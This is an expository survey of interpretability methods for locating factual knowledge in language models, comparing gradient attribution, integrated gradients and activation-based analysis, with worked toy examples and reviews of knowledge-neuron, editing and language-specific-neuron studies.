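# Gradient attribution for locating the knowledge behind long answers in language models, compared with activation analysis and causal tracing

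## What it means to locate knowledge in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The capital of Ireland is", a competent model continues with "Dublin". What it learned about Ireland is stored somewhere in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and not in a table of capitals that someone could read. Localization means trying to identify which components of a model are responsible for a given behaviour. When the aim is to locate knowledge, that behaviour is giving a particular answer to a particular question.

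There are practical reasons to try to locate knowledge in a language model. Some facts in the training text go out of date, some were wrong to begin with, and some, such as a private person's address, should never have been included. If the knowledge behind an answer were stored in a few identifiable places, it might be possible to inspect or change it there without retraining the whole model. Researchers have mostly studied single-word answers, but many questions people ask a language model need a sentence or a paragraph, and it isn't obvious that the same methods work for those.

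### From text to the next token

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns each token a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a stack of layers then transforms these vectors. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A thirty-token answer therefore takes thirty predictions, each depending on the tokens before it.

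Inside the stack the model keeps a separate vector for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is simply the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each layer adds twice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing model components, write the update at layer $l$ as

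$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

if one ignores some rescaling steps. The attention block moves information from one token position to another. The feed-forward network, or FFN, processes every position separately. In the Ireland example the prediction of "Dublin" happens at the position of "is", so anything that an FFN computes at the position of "Ireland" has to reach "is" through attention.

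Localization seems feasible because every block only adds to the stream, so one can split the final vector into a sum of contributions and check which of them favoured "Dublin". But the contributions aren't independent. Each block computes its own from the sum of those before it, so a change in layer 5 also changes what every later layer adds.

### The feed-forward network and its neurons

Most of the search for knowledge has gone on in the FFNs. They are large, for one thing: Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, count about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters there. The original FFN consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function $f$ between them:

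$$\text{FFN}(x) = f(xW_1)\,W_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the $d$ numbers of $x$ into a longer hidden vector of $m$ numbers, typically four times as many. The function $f$ acts on each of these numbers separately (the common choice ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero), and $W_2$ turns the result back into a vector of length $d$. A neuron is one component of the hidden vector $f(xW_1)$, and its activation is the value of that component on a given input. Each neuron has one column of $W_1$, which determines the inputs it responds to, and one row of $W_2$, which is the vector it contributes to the output. The base version of BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in a sentence, has 36,864 neurons, with 3,072 in each of its 12 layers.

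Llama and Mistral, two families of openly available models, use a different FFN. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, write it as

$$\text{FFN}(X) = \left(XW_U \odot \text{SiLU}(XW_G)\right)W_D$$

Here $X$ holds the vectors of all token positions as its rows, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero. It works as a gate because an entry of $\text{SiLU}(XW_G)$ near zero suppresses the corresponding entry of $XW_U$. Shazeer (2020) introduced this form as SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* and reported a modest improvement in prediction over the ReLU version. The gated form needs a third matrix, so he cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair.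 He offered no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, but *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls SwiGLU the most widely used variant in recent models.

What counts as a neuron is now a little less clear. The natural way to extend the old definition is to call each component of the product in the brackets a neuron, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) do in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Each neuron then has three weight vectors: two on the input side (one for the gate, one for the linear factor $XW_U$) and one on the output side. They point out that its activation can be strongly negative when the gate is open and the linear factor is negative. The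 same neuron can therefore add its output vector on one input and subtract it on another, which a ReLU neuron cannot do.

Chen and colleagues use only the linear factor because it led them to better neurons than the gate did. The choice hardly matters in experiments that change a neuron, because its activation is the product of the two factors. Doubling either factor doubles the activation, and setting either to zero makes it zero. But the choice matters a good deal when ranking neurons by the size of a factor, since a neuron with a large linear factor and a nearly closed gate contributes almost nothing. Chen and colleagues mainly study Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 in total.

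### Feed-forward networks as key-value memories

The idea that these neurons hold knowledge comes largely from Geva and colleagues, who rewrote the two-layer FFN as a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

The vector $k_i$ is the neuron's column of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is its row of $W_2$. They call $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value, by analogy with a memory that retrieves a stored item by matching its key. The better the input matches the key, the larger the activation $a_i$, and the more of $v_i$ is added to the residual stream. A neuron might respond to the direction in $x$ that represents Ireland and add a vector that raises the score of "Dublin".

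One can write any two-layer network as such a sum, even one with random weights, so whether the keys and values mean anything has to be tested empirically. Geva and colleagues did this in a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 text beginnings that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

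To test the values, the researchers multiplied each $v_i$ by the model's output matrix to find its highest-scoring token, then compared this with the token that followed the key's top example. In the first ten layers the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. That is far above chance but far below what we would expect if each neuron contained a readable fact. The low figure for the lower layers may partly reflect the measurement, because the output matrix isn't necessarily suited to vectors from those layers.

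A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron in it. An FFN's output is therefore usually a blend of many neurons' contributions. Single neurons are often blends too. Zhang and colleagues describe how one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Some researchers therefore prefer to train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split activations into a larger number of less mixed features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum over neurons and concludes that the original neurons are not much harder to interpret than the autoencoders' features.

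So the memory view gives a reason to look in FFNs and a unit to look for, but it doesn't establish that a given fact has its own neuron or handful of neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) explicitly hypothesize the stronger claim that FFN memories store factual knowledge and particular neurons express it.

### Fact triplets and long-form answers

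To test that hypothesis, Dai and colleagues needed facts in a uniform format. They used fact triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A triplet is easy to turn into a query with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is \_\_", and researchers can then read off the probability that the model gives to "Dublin". It is also easy to word the same fact in other ways. The dataset they used averages more than eight templates per relation and contains 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts.

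A good answer to "Why does the Moon have phases?" might be "As the Moon orbits the Earth, we see different amounts of its sunlit half." This is a long-form answer, which has many tokens and can't be reduced to the name of an entity. Unlike a fill-in-the-blank answer, it has no single probability to read off, because the model produces a separate probability for each token. Several of those tokens ("the", "of", "its") depend far more on English grammar than on astronomy. The model could also have given the same explanation in different words, so a low probability for this exact sentence would not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

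To get around this problem and explain a particular answer, every method needs a target score, which is a single number computed from the model's output. The method then measures how that number depends on the neurons. The probability of "Dublin" is the obvious target score for the triplet, but the Moon example has no obvious one, so researchers have to choose, and the neurons a method finds will depend on their choice.

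### Storing, using and editing

The question "where is this knowledge?" has at least three meanings, and the literature doesn't always keep them apart.

Locating knowledge can mean finding the weights that store it. Weights don't change with the input, so the location would have to be the same however someone asks about Ireland's capital, and also when the model is processing unrelated text, such as a recipe.

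Locating knowledge can mean finding which components use it on a particular input. In the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", an attention head that moves information from "Ireland" to "is" may be necessary for the answer without storing anything about Dublin. It might do the same job for France and Paris. Conversely, some weights may encode the fact but contribute to the answer under one wording of the prompt and not another. If setting a neuron to zero lowers the probability of "Dublin", that is evidence that the model uses the neuron to produce the answer, but it isn't enough to conclude that the neuron stores the fact.

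Locating knowledge can also mean finding which components to change in order to alter it. An engineer who wants the model to name a different capital for one country cares about the effects of the change, including whether the new answer holds when the question is rephrased and whether the answers for other countries, such as France, stay the same.

A model may store a fact in one place and use it in another, and an edit may be able to change it somewhere else again. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested one part of this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing pointed to many layers, often outside the range that popular editing methods alter. Yet ROME, one of these methods, could write in a new, false fact at almost any layer. On a scale where 100% means the largest possible gain in the probability of the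 new answer, its edits averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

Hase and colleagues propose that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This remains a conjecture, and they find it puzzling, since one can't shuffle the layers of a transformer without breaking the model. But the result does show that a successful edit at some layer is weak evidence that the fact was there. It also shows why it is loose to write, as they often do, of where a fact "is stored". Causal tracing, as they say in their discussion, concerns where the model carries the information during one run, which in this report's terms is a finding about use.

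### Three families of methods

Activation-based methods select or describe neurons by their activations on inputs, without reference to a particular output. They take little compute and need no target score, but a later layer can cancel the effect of a neuron with a large activation.

Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a question with noise so that the model no longer gives the answer. It then restores internal states from a clean run, one at a time, to see which ones bring the answer back. This measures the effect of a real intervention, but it requires a separate run of the model for each state tested.

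Gradient attribution scores a neuron by the derivative of the target score with respect to the neuron's activation, usually multiplied by the activation. It links neurons to a particular answer, just as causal tracing links hidden states to a particular answer. It can score all neurons at once.

A derivative measures how much an output changes per small change in an input. Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 and the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60. If raising the activation to 2.1 would raise the probability to 0.61, the derivative is about 0.01 divided by 0.1, or 0.1. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all 352,256 neurons. The procedure used to train neural networks computes them all in a single backward pass through the model, so there is no need to change each neuron in turn.

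Multiplying by the activation turns the slope into an estimate of what the neuron is worth. Write $F$ for the target score and $a$ for the activation. If the slope stayed the same all the way down to zero, then removing the neuron would change the score by

$$F(0) - F(a) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

which in the example is a drop of 0.2, from 0.60 to 0.40. The slope usually does not stay the same. When the model is already almost certain of "Dublin", a small nudge to any neuron barely moves the probability and the slopes are close to zero, even for a neuron whose removal would ruin the answer. Integrated gradients, the version that Dai and colleagues use, deals with this by adding up slopes along the whole way from zero to the actual activation.

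## How gradient attribution scores a neuron for one question and one answer

Consider a toy model with three neurons, A, B and C, that feed directly into the probability of "Dublin". Their activations are 5, 2 and 1. The model multiplies these by the weights 0, 1 and 3, adds the results to a bias of −1, and passes the total through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

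$$P = \sigma(0\cdot 5 + 1\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 1 - 1) = \sigma(4) = 0.982$$

A real model has many layers between most of its neurons and the output, but this one is small enough to check every score by hand.

A ranks first by activation, but its weight is zero, so the probability of "Dublin" would be 0.982 whether A's activation was 5 or 500. Activations alone can't reveal that A has no effect, but the gradient does, because the derivative of $P$ with respect to A's activation is zero.

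### From the gradient to gradient times activation

The slope of the sigmoid at any point is $P(1-P)$, which here is 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.0177. Multiplying this by each neuron's weight gives the plain gradient: 0 for A, 0.018 for B and 0.053 for C.

The gradient alone doesn't measure how much a neuron's current activation contributes to the answer. Suppose we add a fourth neuron with a weight of 10 and an activation of 0. Its derivative is 0.177, more than three times C's, yet it contributes nothing to this answer. Multiplying each derivative by the neuron's activation corrects for this. The fourth neuron now scores 0, and the other three score 0, 0.035 and 0.053.

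A score can also be negative. If B's weight were −1, its activation would lower the probability of "Dublin", and setting B to zero would raise it. A method that keeps only the highest scores never selects such neurons, even though they affect the answer.

### Saturation

Gradient times activation ranks the three neurons correctly, but its scores are much too small. Setting C to zero lowers the total inside the sigmoid from 4 to 1 and the probability from 0.982 to 0.731. That drop of 0.251 is nearly five times C's score of 0.053. Setting only B to zero lowers the probability by 0.101, nearly three times B's score of 0.035.

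The cause is saturation. At a total of 4, the model is already on the flat top of the S-shaped sigmoid, and the slope gets steeper as C shrinks. The derivative of $P$ with respect to C is 0.053 at C's full activation of 1, 0.210 at half that activation, and 0.590 at zero. Gradient times activation uses only the derivative at full activation, 0.053.

In the toy model, we can avoid the problem by attributing the total inside the sigmoid instead of the probability. The slopes are then constant, and every gradient method gives the same scores of 0, 2 and 3. This doesn't remove saturation inside a real network, though. In a teaching notebook, Potts codes an example with no sigmoid, the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the input matters. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero,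 so gradient times input is also zero.

### Integrated gradients

In the flat-topped example, the path runs from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Integrated gradients averages these slopes to get 0.5, then multiplies by the length of the path, 2, to get 1, which is the actual difference in output.

Dai and colleagues apply this to a single neuron as follows. Let $\bar a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ when the model reads the prompt normally. Let $P(v)$ be the probability of the correct answer when a program forces that neuron to the value $v$ and lets the model compute everything else. The score is

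$$\text{Attr}(i) = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the actual activation, running from 0 to 1. They describe calculating the integral directly as intractable, so they take the slope at 20 evenly spaced points and average:

$$\text{Attr}(i) \approx \frac{\bar a_i}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar a_i\right)}{\partial a_i}$$

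This is called a Riemann sum. For neuron C it gives 0.238, about 5% below the exact integral of 0.251, because each step uses the slope at its upper end, where the curve is flatter. More steps would reduce the error but require more gradient computations.

The exact figure of 0.251 is also what C's removal cost us earlier, and this is no coincidence. By the chain rule, $\bar a_i$ times the slope is the rate at which $P$ changes as $\alpha$ grows. Adding up a rate of change along a path gives the total change, so

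$$\text{Attr}(i) = P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$$

If only one neuron varies, its integrated gradient equals its ablation effect, which is the probability with the neuron unchanged minus the probability with the neuron set to zero. The 20 gradients approximate this difference, but running the model once more with the neuron set to zero gives it exactly.

Taken literally, the formula is therefore inefficient, because if each neuron needs its own path, a single backward pass can no longer score all neurons.

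### Scaling a whole layer together

The obvious way to get it back is to scale every neuron in a layer by the same $\alpha$ at the same time. Each step then needs one backward pass for the whole layer, and 20 steps give a score for every neuron in it:

$$\text{Attr}_{\text{joint}}(i) = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_1, \dots, \alpha \bar a_m)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

But this changes what the score means. By the same chain-rule argument, the scores of all $m$ neurons now add up to the effect of removing the entire layer:

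$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Attr}_{\text{joint}}(i) = P(\bar a_1, \dots, \bar a_m) - P(0, \dots, 0)$$

In the toy model, removing all three neurons leaves only the bias, so the probability falls from 0.982 to $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$, a loss of 0.713. The neurons raise the total from −1 to 4. B supplies 2 of those 5 units and C supplies 3, so B gets two-fifths of the 0.713 and C gets three-fifths.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight | Gradient × activation | Integrated alone | Integrated jointly |
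|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.101 | 0.285 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0.053 | 0.251 | 0.428 |
| Sum | | | 0.088 | 0.352 | 0.713 |

B's joint score of 0.285 is almost three times its ablation effect. When we remove B alone, C keeps the probability high, so B looks less important. When we shrink the whole layer together, C shrinks too and can't make up for the loss of B, so B gets credit for part of the effect that either neuron could supply alone. The joint score is therefore B's share of the layer's effect on the probability, under one particular way of dividing that effect among the neurons. It doesn't predict what happens if someone removes only B.

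The scores also can't simply be added across layers. Removing layer 3, for example, changes what layer 4 computes, so adding the joint scores of both layers would count some effects twice. A researcher who ranks the neurons of all layers in one list is comparing shares of different totals.

In the table, gradient times activation and joint integration both rate B at two-thirds of C. Their scores differ only by a common factor, because every neuron in this model saturates through the same sigmoid. If we select neurons by comparing them with the top scorer, both methods select the same ones, so integration makes no difference. It helps when neurons saturate by different amounts, as in Potts's flat-topped function, where one neuron's slope can be zero while another's is not. That can happen in a real network, but how often it changes the selection has to be measured.

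### Neurons that cover for each other

The gap between the two integrated scores can be much larger than in the table. For example, two neurons might each add 10 to the total, with a bias of −6. With both present, the probability is almost 1. Removing one neuron only lowers it to 0.982, but removing both lowers it to 0.002. Integrating one neuron at a time gives each a score of 0.018, which makes both look irrelevant, while integrating them jointly gives each 0.499.

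Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for pairs like this in multilingual language models. They first suppressed each knowledge neuron separately and kept the ones whose suppression made little difference. They then suppressed these neurons two at a time and recorded the pairs that substantially lowered the probability when both were suppressed. They tested only pairs because the number of possible subsets doubles with every additional neuron. They call the neurons in these pairs degenerate, a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. They conclude that such neurons store the same fact.

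The test doesn't establish that conclusion, because saturation alone would produce the same pattern. One neuron might favour Irish place names and the other capitals, and if either favoured the answer strongly enough on its own, removing the other would have little effect. But the finding is still a good reason not to dismiss a neuron because its individual ablation effect is small.

The same researchers object to starting the path at zero because it ignores the differences between model designs. Instead, they replace one word of the question with a marker (a mask in BERT-type models, an end-of-text marker in GPT-type ones) and start from the neuron's activation on that altered question. They repeat this for each word and add up the scores. The one-neuron identity still holds for each path, but the score is now the effect of moving the neuron from its value on the altered question to its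 actual value. Attribution patching, a related method that takes less compute, also compares two runs but uses a single gradient instead of a path.

### Which version researchers run

Dai and colleagues write their formula for scaling one neuron while the rest of the model is left alone, which would make each score an ablation effect. Their program very likely scaled many neurons together, however, so the published scores are probably shares of a larger effect. They report an average of 13.3 seconds to process a fact with 9 prompts on V100 graphics processors. BERT-base has 36,864 neurons, so 20 steps for each neuron and each prompt would require over 6.6 million gradient computations, or about half a million per second. Scaling one layer at a time would require only 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160, or about 160 per second, which is feasible.

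*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar mismatch. Its formula also moves a single neuron along the path, but they report that integrated gradients took 10 backward passes in their setup, far too few to treat the neurons of an 8-billion-parameter model separately. In both cases, it is safer to infer what the scores mean from the procedure than from the notation.

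Part of the confusion comes from the history of the method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to attribute a network's output to its inputs, such as the words of a sentence, and they scaled all inputs together. As Arora and colleagues explain in an appendix, the original paper did not apply the method to neurons inside the network, and later researchers filled the gap in different ways. Their appendix compares three:

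- Conductance scales the model's input from a baseline to the actual input and lets the neurons change as they will. At each step it multiplies the slope with respect to a neuron by how much that neuron has just changed, then adds up the results. Arora and colleagues consider this arguably the most principled extension, but recent benchmarks don't use it.
- IG-inputs follows the same path but averages the slopes first and then multiplies by the neuron's total change. This is close to conductance if the neuron changes at a steady pace. If most of its change happens in one short stretch of the path, the average gives too little weight to the slopes there.
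- IG-activations keeps the question fixed and scales the activations themselves, as if they were inputs.

Arora and colleagues use IG-activations. In one set of experiments, the path starts from the neuron's activation on a contrasting sentence ("The parent" instead of "The parents"). In another, it starts from zero, which gives their formula the same form as that of Dai and colleagues.

The choice matters because people often justify integrated gradients by the axioms it satisfies. A Stanford course handout lists two of them. Sensitivity requires that if two inputs differ in only one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Implementation invariance requires that two models get the same attributions if they always produce the same output for the same input. A third axiom, completeness, requires that the scores add up to the difference between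 the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

These guarantees are weaker inside a network. Arora and colleagues point out that the versions for internal components need not satisfy the original axioms. Joint scaling preserves completeness within the layer, but implementation invariance is of little use for neurons, because two models can behave identically yet have entirely different neurons.

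### Dai and colleagues' experiments on BERT

In a 2021 paper, Dai and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the search for factual knowledge. They studied the base version of BERT, using the 27,738 facts and several wordings per fact from the dataset described earlier. They dropped relations with fewer than four wordings, which left 34 relations. Every answer was a single word, and they scored neurons only at the blank, where BERT makes its prediction.

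"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" first selects, for each prompt, the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score. A selected neuron might be responding to the grammar of that particular sentence rather than to the fact, so the paper compares the prompts for each fact and keeps only the neurons selected for most of them. The required proportion starts at 70% and is adjusted for each relation, 5 percentage points at a time, until the average fact has between two and five neurons. The paper calls these knowledge neurons.

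This filter removes neurons tied to one wording, but not neurons that respond to something all the wordings share. Every prompt about Ireland's capital mentions Ireland and has "Dublin" as its answer, so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" whenever a prompt mentions Ireland would pass.

For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the raw activation in place of the integrated gradient. They chose the thresholds for this baseline so that it, too, selected between two and five neurons per fact. The results differ greatly:

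| Measurement | Integrated gradients | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct probability after setting them to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct probability after doubling them | +31.17% | −1.27% |

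The researchers adjusted the thresholds until they got roughly four neurons per fact, so the first row doesn't show how many neurons a fact takes in BERT.

The overlap between the neurons selected for different facts is more informative. When neurons are selected by activation, two facts with different relations share almost half of them on average. The shared neurons are like A in the toy model, which is active on nearly everything and has little to do with the answer. With integrated gradients, facts with different relations share almost no neurons. But facts with the same relation still share an average of 1.23 out of about four, so some of the neurons selected for "Dublin" are probably also selected for "Paris". Those neurons can't be specific to Ireland, and may have more to do with capitals in general or with the kind of word that belongs in the blank.

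The percentages for zeroing and doubling are relative changes, averaged over facts. If the model gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, zeroing the neurons would typically lower it to about 0.43. That is a large effect for four neurons out of 36,864, but about 70% of the correct answer's probability remains, so other parts of BERT also contribute to the answer.

We should expect part of this effect because integrated gradients gives high scores to neurons whose removal lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the test measures the same thing. The doubling experiment is less circular because it raises the activation to twice its normal value, while the integration path stops at the normal value. The gain of 31.17% therefore shows that the effect continues outside the range used to compute the score.

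Activation is also a weak baseline. Dai and colleagues mention gradient times input as a reasonable baseline in their discussion of earlier work, but they didn't test the corresponding score for neurons. Their results show that taking the answer into account helps when choosing neurons, but not that using 20 gradients works better than using one.

### Testing the neurons on text from the web

The researchers also checked whether the neurons respond to the same facts in sentences that weren't used to select the neurons. They collected 210,217 texts from Bing containing both the subject and the object of a fact, and masked the object. For one control group, they collected 266,020 texts that contained the subject, whether or not they contained the object, and masked random words. A second control group consisted of randomly sampled prompts.

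The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on the texts with both entities, 0.019 on those chosen only for the subject, and −0.018 on the random ones. For the neurons selected by activation, the averages were 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244, so they were highly active regardless of the text. Zero seems a reasonable baseline for the knowledge neurons, since it is close to their usual activation on unrelated text.

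The comparison with the subject-only texts has a weakness, because the missing word is always the object in the first group, such as a city, but can be any word in the control group. A neuron that becomes active whenever BERT predicts a city name would show the same difference, even if it had no connection to a particular fact.

The individual examples offer some evidence against this simple explanation. For Ireland's capital, the method selected two neurons, in layers 9 and 10. Their average activation was 5.77 on a text that described Dublin as Ireland's capital and largest city, and −0.30 on a text that invited readers to enjoy Dublin in "Ireland's famed city". Both texts mention Ireland and have "Dublin" as the missing word, so neither a general expectation of a city nor the pairing of the two names explains the difference. The neurons seem to respond to the relation "capital of". However,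 these texts are hand-picked extremes, and a neuron for "capital of" could be just as active for France. Later researchers have questioned whether knowledge neurons hold knowledge at all.

The open-source project *knowledge neurons* repeated the zeroing and doubling experiments on the uncased version of BERT-base, which ignores capital letters. The results look similar overall, but suppressing the neurons for one fact affected unrelated facts somewhat more than in the original experiments. The developers suspect that their "unrelated" prompts sometimes expressed the same fact in different words, which would make the neurons look less specific than they are. The developers had not yet rerun the experiment to check.

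### First attempts at editing

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts through these neurons. To replace one answer with another, they subtracted the vector for the old answer from each knowledge neuron's output vector and added eight times the vector for the new one. To protect other facts, they used only neurons shared by fewer than 10% of the facts with the same relation. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became its top prediction in 34.4%. The same changes to random neurons gave 4.7% and 0%. The choice of neurons therefore matters, but about two-thirds of the edits failed to produce the intended answer.

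In another experiment, they tried to erase a whole relation by finding the 20 neurons that came up most often among its facts and setting their output vectors to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the right words. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity on that relation from 1,450 to 2,996, and on all other relations only from 120.3 to 121.6. Erasing work locations raised perplexity by 141.2% on that relation but had a larger side effect, a 10.1% rise on the others. The initial value of 1,450 means that BERT was already poor at predicting places of birth, so this example is weak evidence about erasing facts that a model knows well.

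## What activation patterns show and what they leave out

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run the model on a lot of text and record when the neuron activates. Lists of the texts that activate a neuron most, like those Geva and colleagues compiled, are easy to read but show only the neuron's strongest responses. A neuron whose 25 strongest inputs are all about television may also respond weakly to thousands of texts about other things.

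Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted every activation instead. They studied OPT, a family of openly available models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either active or exactly zero. The method needs only forward passes, and they processed even the largest model on a single graphics processor by loading one layer at a time.

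Many neurons stayed inactive across more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal text and other material. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead in this sense, though some of them may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the model.

Many of the other neurons in the first half respond to a single word. A neuron counted as a token detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens was present, and if five or fewer tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, most of which cover variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

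A neuron can activate on a word and still make the model less likely to write it. The output vector of the neuron for "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow the word, and lowers the score of "weather" itself. For over 80% of the token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger them.

Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the text is about. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons each respond to their own set of positions, and together they cover every position. Voita and colleagues argue that these neurons don't fit the view of FFNs as key-value memories, because their keys match no pattern in the text. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, possibly because it normalizes its vectors after each block rather than before. If so, some of these patterns may depend on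 small design choices.

### Comparing neurons across models

If a neuron represents something important, we might expect a second model trained on the same text to have a similar one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five versions of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

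With so many candidates, the best match will look fairly good by chance. They therefore subtracted the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5. They acknowledge that there is no principled reason for that threshold. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed in GPT2-medium, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small.

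The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to places in Canada or to medical text, and some were positional neurons like those in OPT. Gurnee and colleagues take the low overall percentage of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a model's behaviour. The remaining neurons may still be useful, since two models could represent the same fact with different combinations of neurons.

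They also examined output vectors and found neurons in the last layers that lower the scores of a whole group of tokens, such as years. The neurons that suppress years are active far more often when the next token is a year. The researchers guess that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and so keep the model from being overconfident. Someone who searched for "year neurons" by comparing activations before years with activations before other words would find these neurons but wrongly conclude that they raise the scores of years.

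### Neurons that respond to one language

Activations become more informative when we compare them across categories of input. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used this idea to look for the neurons that handle each language. They ran Llama-2, BLOOM and other models on Wikipedia articles, with 100 million tokens per language, and measured the fraction of tokens $p_k$ on which each neuron was active in language $k$. They then rescaled the fractions to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

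$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} p'_k \log p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages. If a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of six other languages, its entropy is 0.75. If it were active on 60% of tokens in all seven languages, its entropy would be 1.95, the highest possible value.

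A neuron that is active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of the others also gets 0.75, because the rescaling removes the overall level of activity. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and kept only those active on more than a minimum share of tokens in at least one language (51.5% for Llama-2-70B). In gated models, they counted a neuron as active if its gate value was positive. This ignores the linear factor, so an "active" neuron might still contribute almost nothing.

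The method selected about 23,000 neurons in Llama-2-70B, mostly in the first and last few layers. To test them, the researchers set the neurons for one language to zero and asked GPT-4 to grade the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the grade for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The neurons were less specific among related languages. The grade for French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50 without the French neurons and to 2.57 without the Spanish ones.

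The researchers also steered the model by raising neurons' activations to their average for a language. Llama-2-70B answered 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian before this intervention and 99% after it. The graded quality of the answers rose slightly, from 4.16 to 4.28.

Choosing neurons by comparing languages worked much better than choosing those active on more than 95% of a language's tokens. The 95% threshold didn't produce clear language-specific effects.

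Several later studies adopted the entropy score. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) used it to select neurons for manipulating a model's language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied it to programming languages and warned that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the score can count a neuron as language-specific even if several languages share it.

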